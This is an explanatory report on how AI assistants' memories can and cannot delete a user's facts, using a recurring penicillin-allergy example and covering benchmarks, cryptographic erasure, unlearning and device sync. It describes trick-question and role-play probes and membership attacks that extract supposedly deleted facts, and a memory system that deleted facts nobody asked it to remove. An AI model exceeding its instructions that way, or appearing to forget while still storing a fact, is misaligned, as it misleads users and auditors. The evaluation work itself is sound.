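Lineage can be used to find data that software derived from the March remark, but not independent evidence of the allergy. The store might also hold a chat about a rash, a note that the dentist had replaced amoxicillin with a different antibiotic, and a receipt for a medical bracelet. Together these suggest the allergy, even though none of them states it.

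*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It contains 456 hand-designed secrets in 15 fictional conversations, each lasting one to three months and averaging 2,893 messages. One message discloses each secret, and about eight others support it without stating it. None of these supporting messages reveals the secret alone, but on average 16 different combinations of them do. Breaking all the combinations takes three deletions on average and never more than five.

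In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm belonging to the chief financial officer's wife. The fact can still be inferred from four records: a contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, dinner records name the owner's husband, and a staff list gives his job.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four language models and three levels of deletion. After deletion, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about each secret and let it decline to answer. They asked each question once using the system's own search and once after giving the model all the surviving records that came from the evidence or the disclosure. The ranges cover all 20 combinations of design and model.

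| What the software deleted | Secret recovered through the system's own search | Secret recovered from all surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure and everything derived from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Also the ten messages that best matched the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| Instead, ten messages that a model chose from the best twenty | 4–33% | 39–76% |

An assistant's answers make deletion look more successful than it is. An assistant that says it doesn't know a fact may just have failed to find evidence that is still in the store, and a differently worded question or a better search could find it later.

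Ten deletions would have been enough for every secret, but the software often didn't find the right messages. Its twenty candidates contained only about half of the evidence. In a smaller test, deleting all twenty instead of the chosen ten reduced recovery by at most 6.5 points. Choosing ten from sixty candidates instead of twenty reduced it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. Chains like the one about the firm were the hardest, because their messages share names with the request but little of its wording. The same weakness makes a search for amoxicillin miss a note about penicillin, so the software may also miss that note when the user asks it to delete the allergy.

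*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) suggests accepting weaker matches when searching for messages to delete. If a user asked for their location to be deleted, the search might then find a remark about running beside the Seine as well as one about living in Paris. A looser search would presumably also find more unrelated messages.

The highest recovery figures may not predict how often an intruder would recover a deleted fact. Zhang and colleagues gave the model exactly the relevant records, but an intruder would have to find them among thousands. They also designed those records to contain enough evidence to recover the fact, and nobody knows how often real conversations do. A user who wants her allergy deleted may still want to keep her pharmacy receipts, so software should ask before it removes records that only hint at the fact.

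### Telling the assistant to forget

Many users will tell the assistant to forget something rather than open a settings page. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such requests with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 artificial dialogues of about 100 to 3,500 turns each. The dialogues contain 135 requests of six types: to forget one fact, a combination of facts, a whole category such as health, a conclusion that follows from other facts, or everything from a certain period, and to replace an old fact with a new one.

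Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it knew that fact in the control version, so it can't score well by never storing anything. The 1,742 questions also test whether unrelated facts survive, whether the system can learn a similar new fact, and whether trick questions, such as those using role play, can extract the old one.

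A request passes only if the system gets every related question right. No system passed more than 1.5% of requests, or two out of 135, and most passed none. That standard is harsh, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact is enough to fail a request. But the separate scores were also poor, as these results with GPT-5.6-Luna show:

| System | Forgot the fact | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted trick questions |
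|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Plain retrieval | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-MEM | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

In most of these systems, a user's request to forget a fact never triggers a deletion. Plain retrieval stores the request like any other message, so "please forget that I'm allergic to penicillin" becomes one more record of the allergy. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LangMem did delete facts, but with the model tested it also deleted some that nobody had asked it to remove, such as the user's street address.

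Replacing a fact seemed to work much better than deleting one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually remained, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the trick questions about it. If the user reported a negative allergy test in October, the assistant would probably stop warning her about amoxicillin but could still reveal that she once had a penicillin allergy on file.

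Xie and colleagues tested deletion requests made in conversation, but an application can also call a delete command, such as the one in Mem0. The test results suggest that developers should connect conversational requests to such a command rather than rely on the memory system to act on them.

### Destroying keys instead of finding every copy

Deleting a memory from an external store can leave its text on disk. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then used its search and delete functions to remove every matching memory. Afterwards no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three were still in the files on disk. One reason is that Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

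Vector stores have a similar problem. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 embeddings from the database ChromaDB and found all 500 still in its index file. The database had only marked them for searches to skip. The researchers recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from deleted embeddings of Wikipedia biographies. They recovered almost nothing from those of intensive-care notes full of medical shorthand, though a better reconstruction model might recover more.

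Cryptographic erasure makes every copy of a record unreadable, including those in old index files and backups, without overwriting the files. The software encrypts each record and destroys the key when the user wants the record gone. But if each record has its own independent key, destroying the key to a user's remark leaves a separately stored summary of that remark readable.

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues propose, makes the key of each derived record depend on the keys of its parents, meaning the records it came from:

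key(remark) = *F*(*S*, remark)

key(summary) = *H*(key(remark), keys of the other parents, *F*(*S*, summary))

key(profile) = *H*(key(summary), keys of the other parents, *F*(*S*, profile))

*S* is a master secret, *F* derives a different value from *S* for each record, and *H* combines its inputs irreversibly. Once the remark's key is gone, the software can't compute the key to the summary, and without the summary's key it can't compute the key to the profile. Both records become unreadable, and the software doesn't have to find them.

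To delete the remark, the software has to change *S* so that it still yields every value except one. This is possible because *S* is the top of a branching tree, and from any point in the tree the software can compute the points below but not those above. In a small tree with eight values, numbered 000 to 111, it would delete 010 by discarding the top and keeping three lower points: the one that leads to 100–111, the one that leads to 000 and 001, and 011 itself. These give the other seven values and reveal nothing about 010. LinEra's tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 such points.

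The system must also identify each record's parents. Its strict rule counts as parents everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote the record. A looser rule counts only the three items most similar to the record.

Ameur and colleagues tested both on 128 sessions of LoCoMo conversations, in which they had planted 35 secrets such as door codes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters summarised the sessions and extracted facts from them. The researchers then deleted the 35 messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys.

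| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 35 | Objects erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
| A separate key for each record | 22 | 35 |
| LinEra, looser rule | 3 | 56 |
| LinEra, strict rule | 0 | 526 |

Ordinary deletion did so badly because all 35 secrets remained in the raw bytes of the files. A thief who copied the disk could read those bytes, but someone chatting with the assistant couldn't. The 22 secrets that survived deletion with separate keys are more worrying for everyday use because they remained in readable summaries and facts. Of these, 14 were exact and the other eight revealed at least the topic, such as the existence of a door code. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 71 secrets, the attacker recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 with separate keys and none with the strict rule.

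The strict rule also destroys a lot of unrelated memory. If the model saw the penicillin remark while it was writing a note about Rioja, the note goes too. Deleting one message erased 58 derived memories on average, in conversations that had produced about 190 each. A memory written from *f* messages survives the random deletion of a share *p* of all messages with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

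When users delete 1% of messages, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving. In the main test, a derived memory drew on an average of 167 messages, directly or through earlier summaries, which lowers that chance to 19%. The measured loss was 74.8% of all derived memories.

Most of this loss is avoidable. In the run with the larger model, deleting 1% of messages cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the affected summaries from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. Having the model extract facts from only four messages at a time instead reduced the loss to 3.8% and raised the score before any deletion to 31.8.

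LinEra does not cover a separate email from the pharmacy, evidence that could let someone infer the allergy, or a copy that left the system before the deletion request. The provider also has to destroy the old master secret properly. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave the key on disk, as with any other deleted text.

### What ChatGPT's controls delete

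ChatGPT stores chats and memories separately, and most of its controls affect only one of them. The table draws on OpenAI's memory page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a chat | Nothing | The chat and anything ChatGPT remembered from it |
| "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, but ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
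| Delete a chat | The chat and any data from connected apps stored in it | A saved memory made from it, and files saved separately |
| Delete a saved memory | That memory | Mentions in past chats |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
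| Disconnect an app | Future access to the app | Chats that already used its data |

If the user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats she has kept, including the September one about amoxicillin.

A deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it must keep the chat for security or legal obligations, or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. Backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days. OpenAI also warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate, but gives no deadline for removing a fact from the summary after the user deletes its source. A deadline would be useful, because in Jarin and colleagues' audit ChatGPT still disclosed facts 48 hours after they had deleted everything they could.

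### Deleting the penicillin fact, step by step

None of these studies follows a deletion from the user's request to the last backup, but together they suggest how a provider could carry one out. The most important rule about order, from Zhao and colleagues, is to withdraw every affected record before repairing any. Otherwise the agent can keep using and copying the old fact during the repair.

1. Confirm the request. The software asks whether the user wants to delete the allergy or correct it, and warns her that the assistant may no longer take it into account when she asks about antibiotics. It logs the request by record number, without repeating the fact. The check is to search the memory for the request itself.
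2. Find the sources. The software searches chats, files and connected apps for penicillin, then for related words such as amoxicillin and rash, and looks up records that mention the dentist. The user decides what to do with records that only hint at the allergy. The check is to repeat the search in different words until nothing new turns up.
3. Withdraw everything affected. The software follows the lineage from each source to the extracted fact, embedding, summary, profile entry and cached prompts, and blocks the agent from reading them. The check is to request each item through the agent's own tools, which should fail every time.
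4. Delete the sources and the direct copies. This includes the assistant's own replies that mention the allergy. The check is to look in the database and its history tables for each record number.
5. Rebuild the summary and profile from the surviving records, without showing the model the old versions. The check is that the allergy has gone and the note about Rioja is still there. Only then do the new versions go back into use. Some items may be impossible to rebuild: after deletions, Zhao and colleagues restored only 22% of the repairable items in one test and 5% in another.
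6. Clean the storage. The software rebuilds the vector index and overwrites the free space in the database, or destroys the keys. The check is to search the raw files for the text and the old embeddings, and to try to decrypt what is left with the current keys.
7. Deal with backups. If destroying a key has not already made them unreadable, the provider lets them expire and keeps a list of deleted record numbers to apply after any restoration. Devices that were offline need the same list when they reconnect. The check is to restore a backup on an isolated machine, apply the list and search again.
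8. Keep the fact from coming back. The next time the software reads the user's email, it could extract the allergy again, so it should exclude the pharmacy's message. It can also compare new memories with a keyed fingerprint of the deleted one, which doesn't reveal the text. Saleh and colleagues found that such a filter blocks exact copies, but it can't recognise a rewording. The check is to run the import again and look for new entries.
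9. Question the agent in a new session, directly, indirectly and with trick prompts, and give it the surviving records that seem most relevant. The check is to compare its answers with those from an account that never contained the allergy, because a model may guess penicillin without any memory of it. Someone should also read the full replies. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the automatic scorer reported no leaks from two models, although about three quarters of their replies contained the secret.

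## Whether a fact can be deleted from native memory

To erase a record of a penicillin allergy from an external store, the provider mostly has to find all the copies. Native memory may hold only one copy, but it is mixed with everything else in its file. The provider can easily find and delete the whole file. Deleting only the allergy may take simple arithmetic, or it may be practically impossible, or fall somewhere in between, depending on how the system writes its memories.

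### Discarding the whole memory

A provider can always delete a user's entire adapter or memory state. With Metis, the provider resets the memory matrix and its scaling vector to zero. With RPMem, the provider has to delete both the merged memory and the finished adapter, because each contains the allergy. The backbone never changed, so after deletion it responds to her exactly as it would to a new user.

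Deleting a user's memory file completely removes only the copy the provider deletes. Backups of the file, the original chats and any external notes must be handled separately. If the provider also trained a shared component, such as RPMem's gate, on the user's memory, some influence could remain there.

The assistant also loses everything else it had learned about the user, including a nut allergy she may be relying on it to remember. A provider could limit the loss by giving each user several smaller states, such as one for health and one for work. But deleting the health state to remove her penicillin allergy would still remove the nut allergy, and a remark about antibiotics in a chat about a business trip might end up in the work state.

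### Why subtracting a session fails

RPMem's gate merges each new session *q* with the old memory *h*:

*h*_new = *z* *h*_old + (1 − *z*) *q*

Suppose first that *z* is always 0.9. The March chat enters the memory with a weight of 0.1, and each later session multiplies that weight by 0.9. After 20 more sessions, it is

0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.012

About 1.2% of the memory still comes directly from the March chat. If March was the first session, the figure is about 12%, because the memory in *RPMem* starts as a full copy of the first session.

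Neither share is zero, and in the usual four-byte number format, which keeps about seven significant digits, a weight of 0.1 would take well over 100 further sessions to become smaller than the rounding error. The contributions of the most important sessions may also last longest. In RPMem's tests, after one update, a session that introduced a new subject kept 1.31 times as much of its contribution as one that added detail to a known subject. After 60 updates, it kept 6.64 times as much. A session that first mentions a drug allergy could well be one that introduces a new subject.

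With a constant *z*, the provider could remove the remark exactly. It would re-encode the March chat without the remark, giving *q*′ instead of *q*, and add 0.012 × (*q*′ − *q*) to the current memory.

But RPMem's *z* isn't constant. The gate computes it for each session as

*z*_t = σ(*W*[*h*_(t−1); *q*_t] + *b*)

where *W* and *b* are fixed after training and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The old memory *h* is one of the inputs. Once it contains the allergy, the allergy affects how much the gate keeps of every later session, including sessions about other things.

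The table follows one number in the memory through the next session, with invented values.

| | With the allergy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after the March session | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Gate value for the April session | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| April session | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Memory after the April session | 0.77 | 0.29 |

The memory holds a value of 0.77, and the provider wants to change it to 0.29, the value it would have had if the user had never mentioned the allergy. The allergy's direct contribution is 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.54, and subtracting it gives 0.23. The result is wrong because the April session entered with a weight of 0.1 instead of the 0.3 it would have had without the remark. That error then affects the gate for the May session and the sessions after it. It is an open question whether anyone could infer the allergy from such errors, but the provider couldn't truthfully say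 that the memory was the same as if the user had never made the remark.

### Replaying the later sessions

To remove the remark exactly, the provider has to restore the memory from before the March chat, encode that chat without the remark, and run all the later sessions through the gate again. At RPMem's measured speed of 0.043 seconds per session, repeating 20 sessions would take less than a second.

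The difficulty is that the provider needs the later sessions and either a saved copy of the memory from before March or all the earlier sessions. It could store the encoded sessions instead of the text, but these are personal data too, and removing one remark from a session requires that session's text.

In practice, a provider can delete one fact exactly only if it has kept the original text of everything else. A provider that deleted its transcripts to protect privacy would have to either reset the whole memory or accept an approximate removal.

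The later transcripts need cleaning too. If the assistant warned the user in September that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin and that she is allergic to it, replaying that chat would put the allergy back in the model's memory. Before replaying the transcripts, the provider therefore has to search them for other mentions, as it would have to search an external store.

### When subtraction works, and when it does damage

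Some native memories allow a fact to be deleted by subtraction. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a memory that is the sum of its entries, each of which combines a key and a value. To erase a fact, the software recomputes the fact's entries from the original words and subtracts them. In a test with five facts, recall of the erased fact fell to chance and recall of the other four was unharmed. The result also held for texts four times as long as those used in training. *Towards Version-aware Operations and Transaction Memories for Multi-layer MeMo* (2026) describes a matrix memory that supports deletion in the same way.

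This works because each entry depends only on its own text. The software needs to keep the text of any entry it may have to delete, but not the rest of the history.

The delta rule, which Metis uses in a gated form, doesn't have this property. It writes the difference between the new value and the value the matrix already returns for that key, so each write depends on the earlier ones. In the earlier two-number example, "drug allergies" has the key (1, 0) and "penicillin" the value (3, 1). "Food allergies" has the key (0.6, 0.8) and "nuts" the value (2.6, 0.4).

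Suppose the software writes penicillin first and nuts second. Because the keys overlap, a lookup for food allergies already returns (1.8, 0.6) before the second write. The rule therefore writes only the difference, (0.8, −0.2), after which the lookup correctly returns (2.6, 0.4).

If the provider now subtracts the original penicillin write, the lookup for food allergies returns (0.8, −0.2), so the deletion has corrupted the memory of the nut allergy. The nut entry is off by (1.8, 0.6), which is exactly 0.6 times the value for penicillin. Anyone who knew the correct nut entry could therefore work out what the provider had deleted.

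The feature that lets the delta rule replace an old fact with a new one also makes its writes hard to undo. Metis complicates removal further because what the model reads from its memory in one layer affects what later layers process and store. Exact removal would therefore also require replay.

### Telling Metis to forget

A user can also remove a fact from Metis by asking it to. The model processes a request such as "Please forget that Alice likes burgers" like any other message, and the trained memory blocks turn it into a change in the state.

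According to State of AI's summary of *Metis*, some training examples require the model to forget one fact without losing others. One of the three training objectives, the operation loss, penalises a memory state that doesn't reflect a command such as "forget". Another rewards the model for being able to reconstruct what it stored, and the third discourages interference and leakage between memories.

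State of AI reports that, in the case studies, an instruction to forget removed the fact from the state, but the model's immediate reply still repeated it. The model stopped mentioning the fact only in later turns. This is probably because Metis updates its memory after each step, so the immediate reply still draws on the old state. The request also names the fact, which puts it in the prompt. A user who asks the assistant to forget her allergy and gets a reply mentioning penicillin might reasonably conclude that it had ignored her.

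The published scores don't settle how reliable forgetting is. Metis-27B has a low average of 24.8 on MemOps, a benchmark of memory operations, but that average also covers operations other than forgetting.

A model can also learn to behave as if a fact were gone without removing it. Suppose the model responds to the request by writing an empty value, (0, 0), under "drug allergies" with a write strength of 0.9. The stored value falls from (3, 1) to (0.3, 0.1). This remainder may be too small to affect an answer, but it still points in exactly the same direction as "penicillin". These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Metis, but a training objective that rewards correct behaviour does not guarantee that the remainder is zero.

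### Why silence doesn't prove removal

A fact is deleted only when the model no longer stores it. A model may also omit a fact it still stores, because the fact is stored too weakly to affect the answer, the question didn't trigger it, or the model has learned not to mention it.

*Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026), a paper on systems that analyse documents, gives a precise definition. It measures leakage as the mutual information between the deleted material *X* and the state *S*′ after deletion:

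Leak = *I*(*X*; *S*′)

This is zero only if the two are statistically independent, in which case even an ideal observer who saw the whole state would learn nothing about the deleted material. No tester can try every possible way of reading a state, so the paper defines its practical measure of forgetting relative to a particular set of probes. A better probe can always lower the score. The paper ranks certified non-recoverability as the highest of five levels of deletion, above changing the model's parameters.

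Even with external memory, ordinary questions can miss information that survives deletion. In the MemCut tests, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of recoverable secrets that a system's own search failed to reveal. For one memory design, this share was 5–9% before any deletion, 39–42% after the software deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it, and 76–82% after the most thorough deletion. An auditor can read the surviving records in an external store, but to check a memory state, the auditor has to train a classifier or compare the state with a clean one.

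The best available test of deletion is to compare an assistant's answers after the deletion with those from a memory rebuilt as if the record had never existed. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) reports this test on 96 histories. The answers about the deleted record matched exactly in 77 of them, or in 87 after allowing for minor differences in form.

Matching answers can still mislead, because both versions may be wrong in the same way. In one history, the correct answer was 38, but the assistant answered 37 even with the record still present. It also answered 37 with the record deleted and with the memory rebuilt, so its failure to say 38 wasn't evidence of deletion. A good test also compares the answers with those from the original memory, and includes questions about other facts to check for damage. In this study, the assistant answered 46 of 96 such questions correctly before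 the deletion and 44 after it.

A clean test of deletion in RPMem or Metis would compare the edited state with one rebuilt by replaying the user's history without the deleted fact. A provider that can do this for a user might as well give her the rebuilt state and discard the edited one. The comparison is therefore more useful on test accounts containing canaries (planted facts), where it could show whether a faster deletion method is good enough.

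Keeping a user's state from both before and after a deletion is itself risky. Lin and colleagues cite research in which attackers who could query a model before and after unlearning were better at identifying the deleted data than attackers who had only the original. Similarly, if the only change to a user's state was the removal of an allergy, someone with an old backup and the current file could compare them, and the difference would mostly be about that allergy.

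### Removing rows from Li's memory table

Li's method looks much better suited to deletion, because each fact has its own address. To delete a fact, the provider removes its roughly 16 rows from the user's file. When the phrase associated with that fact next appears, the model reads exactly what it would have read before the user told it the fact.

Deletion is exact for the rows the provider removes, but there are three complications. First, a row's address depends only on the words. If the software stored both allergies under "I am allergic to", they share the same rows, and removing one removes the other. The software may also have stored the penicillin fact under several phrasings so that the model could recognise reworded questions. The provider would then need a list of those phrasings to find all the rows.

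The remaining complication comes from the way the software calculates the values in the rows. Li describes three methods:

- a formula that gives the values for one fact in under a millisecond;
- a few steps of training for one fact, which take about a second;
- joint training of all the user's rows, his default above about 30 facts.

The model may read rows for several facts while processing the same text, and those rows can interfere with each other. Joint training reduces this interference, but it also means that the values for the user's favourite wine may depend slightly on the values for her allergy. If the provider deletes only the allergy rows, the wine rows keep values they wouldn't have had if she had never mentioned penicillin.

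This is an inference from the method, not a test result, and the trace might be far too small for anyone to use. A provider could avoid the problem by calculating each fact's rows separately, but that would probably reduce recall for users with many facts. It could also restore all the original rows and train the remaining facts again. That would take longer and require a readable list of those facts, so exact deletion from native memory would again depend on an external record.

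### Shared weights: retraining on partitions

Facts in shared weights are the hardest to remove because they aren't stored in a separate file that can be deleted. The only general way to remove a chat's influence exactly is to retrain the model without that chat. For a large model, this could mean repeating months of computation for one user.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed to delete a fact by partitioning the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, trace this approach to a 2021 method. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. If there are 20 parts and the user's chat is in part 7, the developer retrains only the seventh model, without the chat, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining all 20. The deletion is exact because the other 19 models were never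 trained on the chat.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If *r* people with chats in random parts ask for deletion, the expected share of the *k* models that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*r*

With 20 parts and 60 requests, this is about 95%, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. Using more parts helps, but each model then learns from less data and is likely to be worse. Splitting a frontier model into 20 independently trained models would lose much of its ability. The method is more realistic for adapters on a shared backbone, where the extreme case is a separate adapter for each user.

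### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead of training new ones. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Wang and colleagues point out that this tends to make the model give wrong answers and can damage knowledge it should keep. Other methods add ordinary training on retained data to limit the damage.

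A formal guarantee would say that the result is statistically close to a model that never had the data. In the usual version, for any set of possible models *O*,

Pr[unlearned model in *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *O*] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are small, an observer who sees only the final model can hardly tell which one it is.

Lin and colleagues list the requirements for one such method, certified data removal. The training problem must have a single, smoothly curved minimum, the developer must add secret noise during the original training, and only a limited amount of data can be removed. Training a large language model doesn't meet the first requirement. The guarantee also covers only the new model, and may fail if someone has seen the old one too.

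A deleted fact may remain exposed even if the model exactly matches one retrained without it, when people choose their deletion requests after seeing what the model reveals. Suppose that other users delete certain chats only because an earlier model repeated something from one user's chat about penicillin. Which chats remain then depends on what her chat said, so a model retrained on them could reveal information about it even if her chat is deleted too. Lin and colleagues cite work by Chourasia and Shah showing that deleted values can still be inferred in such cases.

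Cryptographic proofs can show that a provider ran the agreed deletion procedure and left out the data it was asked to delete. If the procedure was only approximate, the proof doesn't show that the deletion worked.

### Facts that return after compression or training

Approximate unlearning can also be undone by quantisation, which makes a model smaller by rounding its weights to a limited set of values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, tested this on models that had been made to forget certain texts. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits.

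Quantisation, which rounds weights to a limited set of values, can undo unlearning because these unlearning methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging anything else. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5. Developers often quantise models to make them cheaper to run, so this could happen without an attacker.

Further training can have a similar effect. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on small amounts of loosely related public text. After training on general information about the Harry Potter books, a model reproduced passages from the books that it was supposed to have forgotten. By analogy, if a provider made a model unlearn a user's medical chat and later trained it on medical articles, some of the chat might become recoverable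 again.

Both studies used models and unlearning methods that are now old, and newer methods may withstand these particular tests. They also tested books and other published text, which a model may have seen many times, rather than a remark by one person. But they show that a fact can be absent from every answer a model gives and still be recoverable from its weights. Retraining on partitions doesn't have this weakness, because the retrained weights never contained the fact.

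### Facts that flow back

Many agents could end up with both an external store and some form of native memory. Wang and colleagues argue that each can then restore a fact that was deleted from the other, which they call backflow.

Suppose the provider deletes "User is allergic to penicillin" from the database but doesn't change the user's adapter. When the assistant later uses the adapter to warn her about amoxicillin, the extraction software reads the chat and writes the allergy back into the database. If the provider instead removes the allergy from the adapter but misses a summary that includes it, the assistant retrieves the summary and mentions the allergy in a reply, and the next update stores it in the adapter again.

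Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, cleans the store first so that later training can't pick the fact up from it:

1. The software adds the targeted records to a blocklist, which immediately stops searches from returning them.
2. It follows the lineage to summaries and other derived items. It deletes those that depend only on the targeted records and marks shared ones as outdated.
3. It deletes the records and their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index once the blocklist exceeds 100 entries.
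4. It trains the weights on two sets of examples. On retained examples, the model learns the right answers as usual. On the forgotten ones, it learns to match the output of a randomly initialised model, which has no knowledge of the subject.

The training objective in the last step is

loss = CE(retained) + *λ* *T*² KL(forgotten)

CE is the ordinary prediction error, and KL measures how far the model's predictions are from the random model's. *λ* sets how strongly the training favours forgetting, and *T* smooths the predictions. In tests of 34 settings, values of *λ* below 0.5 produced too little forgetting, while values of 3 or more reduced accuracy on other questions to 66%.

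Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and an external store of 2,000 entries. They used 100 exam questions from MedQA as the "facts" to forget. They also ran a membership attack, an attempt to distinguish the forgotten questions from ones the model never saw.

| What they cleaned | Forgotten questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly | Attacker's AUC (0.5 is guessing) |
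|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Store only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the store gave the best result on every measure. Changing the weights caused most of the drop in accuracy. Cleaning the store as well lowered accuracy by only another 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, but it made a clearer difference to the membership attack.

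A separate test measured how often the store still supplied a correct answer to the forgotten questions. The figure fell from 78% to 14% on MedQA, from 84% to 30% on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, and from 68% to 26% on a third benchmark. Accuracy on retained questions hardly changed. In a short simulation, the agent stored, used and deleted records, then searched for them. The success rate of searches for deleted records fell from 100% to 0%.

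These results are weaker evidence of deletion than they look, because the model still correctly answered 73% of the questions it was meant to forget. Some of those answers probably came from general medical knowledge, which nobody would want to remove, but it is impossible to say how many without a comparison model that was never trained on the questions. A patient's allergy would be a better test, because a model can't infer it from general medical knowledge.

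The membership attack isn't conclusive either. When 1,000 MedMCQA questions were to be forgotten, one rival method reduced the attacker's score to 0.509, close to guessing, but the model still answered 90% of those questions correctly. The paper also gives identical results for its own method on MedMCQA with 100 and with 1,000 forgotten questions, so one of the tables may be mislabelled.

Training a model to be uncertain could draw attention to the deletion. If an assistant answers confidently about everyone's medicines but is vague about one user's antibiotics, an observer might guess that she had something deleted. Lin and colleagues say the method flattens the model's outputs without erasing anything from its weights, and note that nobody has tested it on one person's history.

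Wang and colleagues offer a case study as evidence of backflow, but their main results don't measure how often deleted facts return. The rate probably depends on how much the model knows without its external store. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) studied models designed to keep facts in an external database rather than in their weights. After a fact was deleted from the database, the weights alone supplied the right answer in only 0.11% of cases, mostly about things that appear often in text. More often, the answer came from a differently worded copy that the deletion had missed.

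For personal memory, a provider can avoid most of the difficulty of deleting a fact by generating the adapter or state from a readable list of facts, so that information flows only from the list to the adapter or state. If a user deletes the record of her penicillin allergy, the provider has to suspend the old adapter before removing the entry from the list and generating a new adapter. Otherwise, a single reply generated with the old adapter that mentions penicillin could put the allergy back on the list.

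## Keeping memory consistent across devices, services and model versions

A deleted fact can also come back from another device. Suppose a user deletes the record of her penicillin allergy on her laptop while her phone is offline. The phone still has its copy, and when it reconnects, the software may put the record back on the laptop. Copies of the same memory, called *replicas*, can disagree like this whenever each can change separately. All the copies can also become wrong at once when a fact stops being true, or unusable when the provider or the user switches to a different model.

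Large consumer assistants normally store memory on the provider's servers, where a user's phone and laptop read the same copy, so there is little to reconcile. Keeping copies consistent matters more when devices store memories themselves, for privacy or so that the assistant works offline.

Some differences in memory are deliberate. With OpenAI's project-only memory, chats in a project can draw on each other but not on chats outside it. A user who had mentioned her allergy outside a project might get no warning about amoxicillin inside it.

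### Versions, clocks and deletion markers

The simplest way to settle a conflict between two copies of a record is to timestamp every change and keep the latest, a rule called last write wins. This rule depends on accurate clocks. Suppose the user edits the allergy record on her phone at 9:50 and corrects it on her laptop at 10:00, after a negative test. If the phone's clock is 20 minutes fast, its edit is timestamped 10:10, and the system keeps the outdated version.

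Version counters avoid this problem. Each record carries one number per device, which goes up when that device changes the record. A record created on the phone starts at (phone 1, laptop 0). After the correction, the laptop's copy is at (1, 1). Both numbers are at least as high as the phone's, so the laptop's version is newer and replaces the phone's. But if the phone has meanwhile made its own edit, its copy is at (2, 0). Each copy now has one higher number, so neither includes the other's edit. The software can detect this conflict but can't tell which version is right. For a drug allergy, it should probably keep both versions, ask the user, and continue warning her until she answers.

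If the laptop deletes a record by just removing it, the phone's remaining copy looks like a new record made on the phone, so the software copies it back to the laptop. To prevent this, the laptop keeps a deletion marker, or tombstone, with the record's number and version but none of its text. When the phone reconnects, the marker's version is newer than that of the phone's copy, so the phone deletes its copy.

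The software has to keep the deletion marker until every device has received it. If it discards markers after 90 days, a tablet that has been offline for six months can copy the deleted allergy record back to the other devices. The provider can keep markers indefinitely, since they are small, or make any device that has been offline for more than 90 days discard its copy of the memory and download a new one.

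Summaries are harder to synchronise than records. If a model on each device writes its own summary, the summaries will differ even when the facts agree, and no version rule can merge them sensibly. It is safer to synchronise the underlying records and let each device rebuild its summary from them. These are standard database techniques, but they seem to have had little published testing on agent memory.

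### Why memory states are hard to merge

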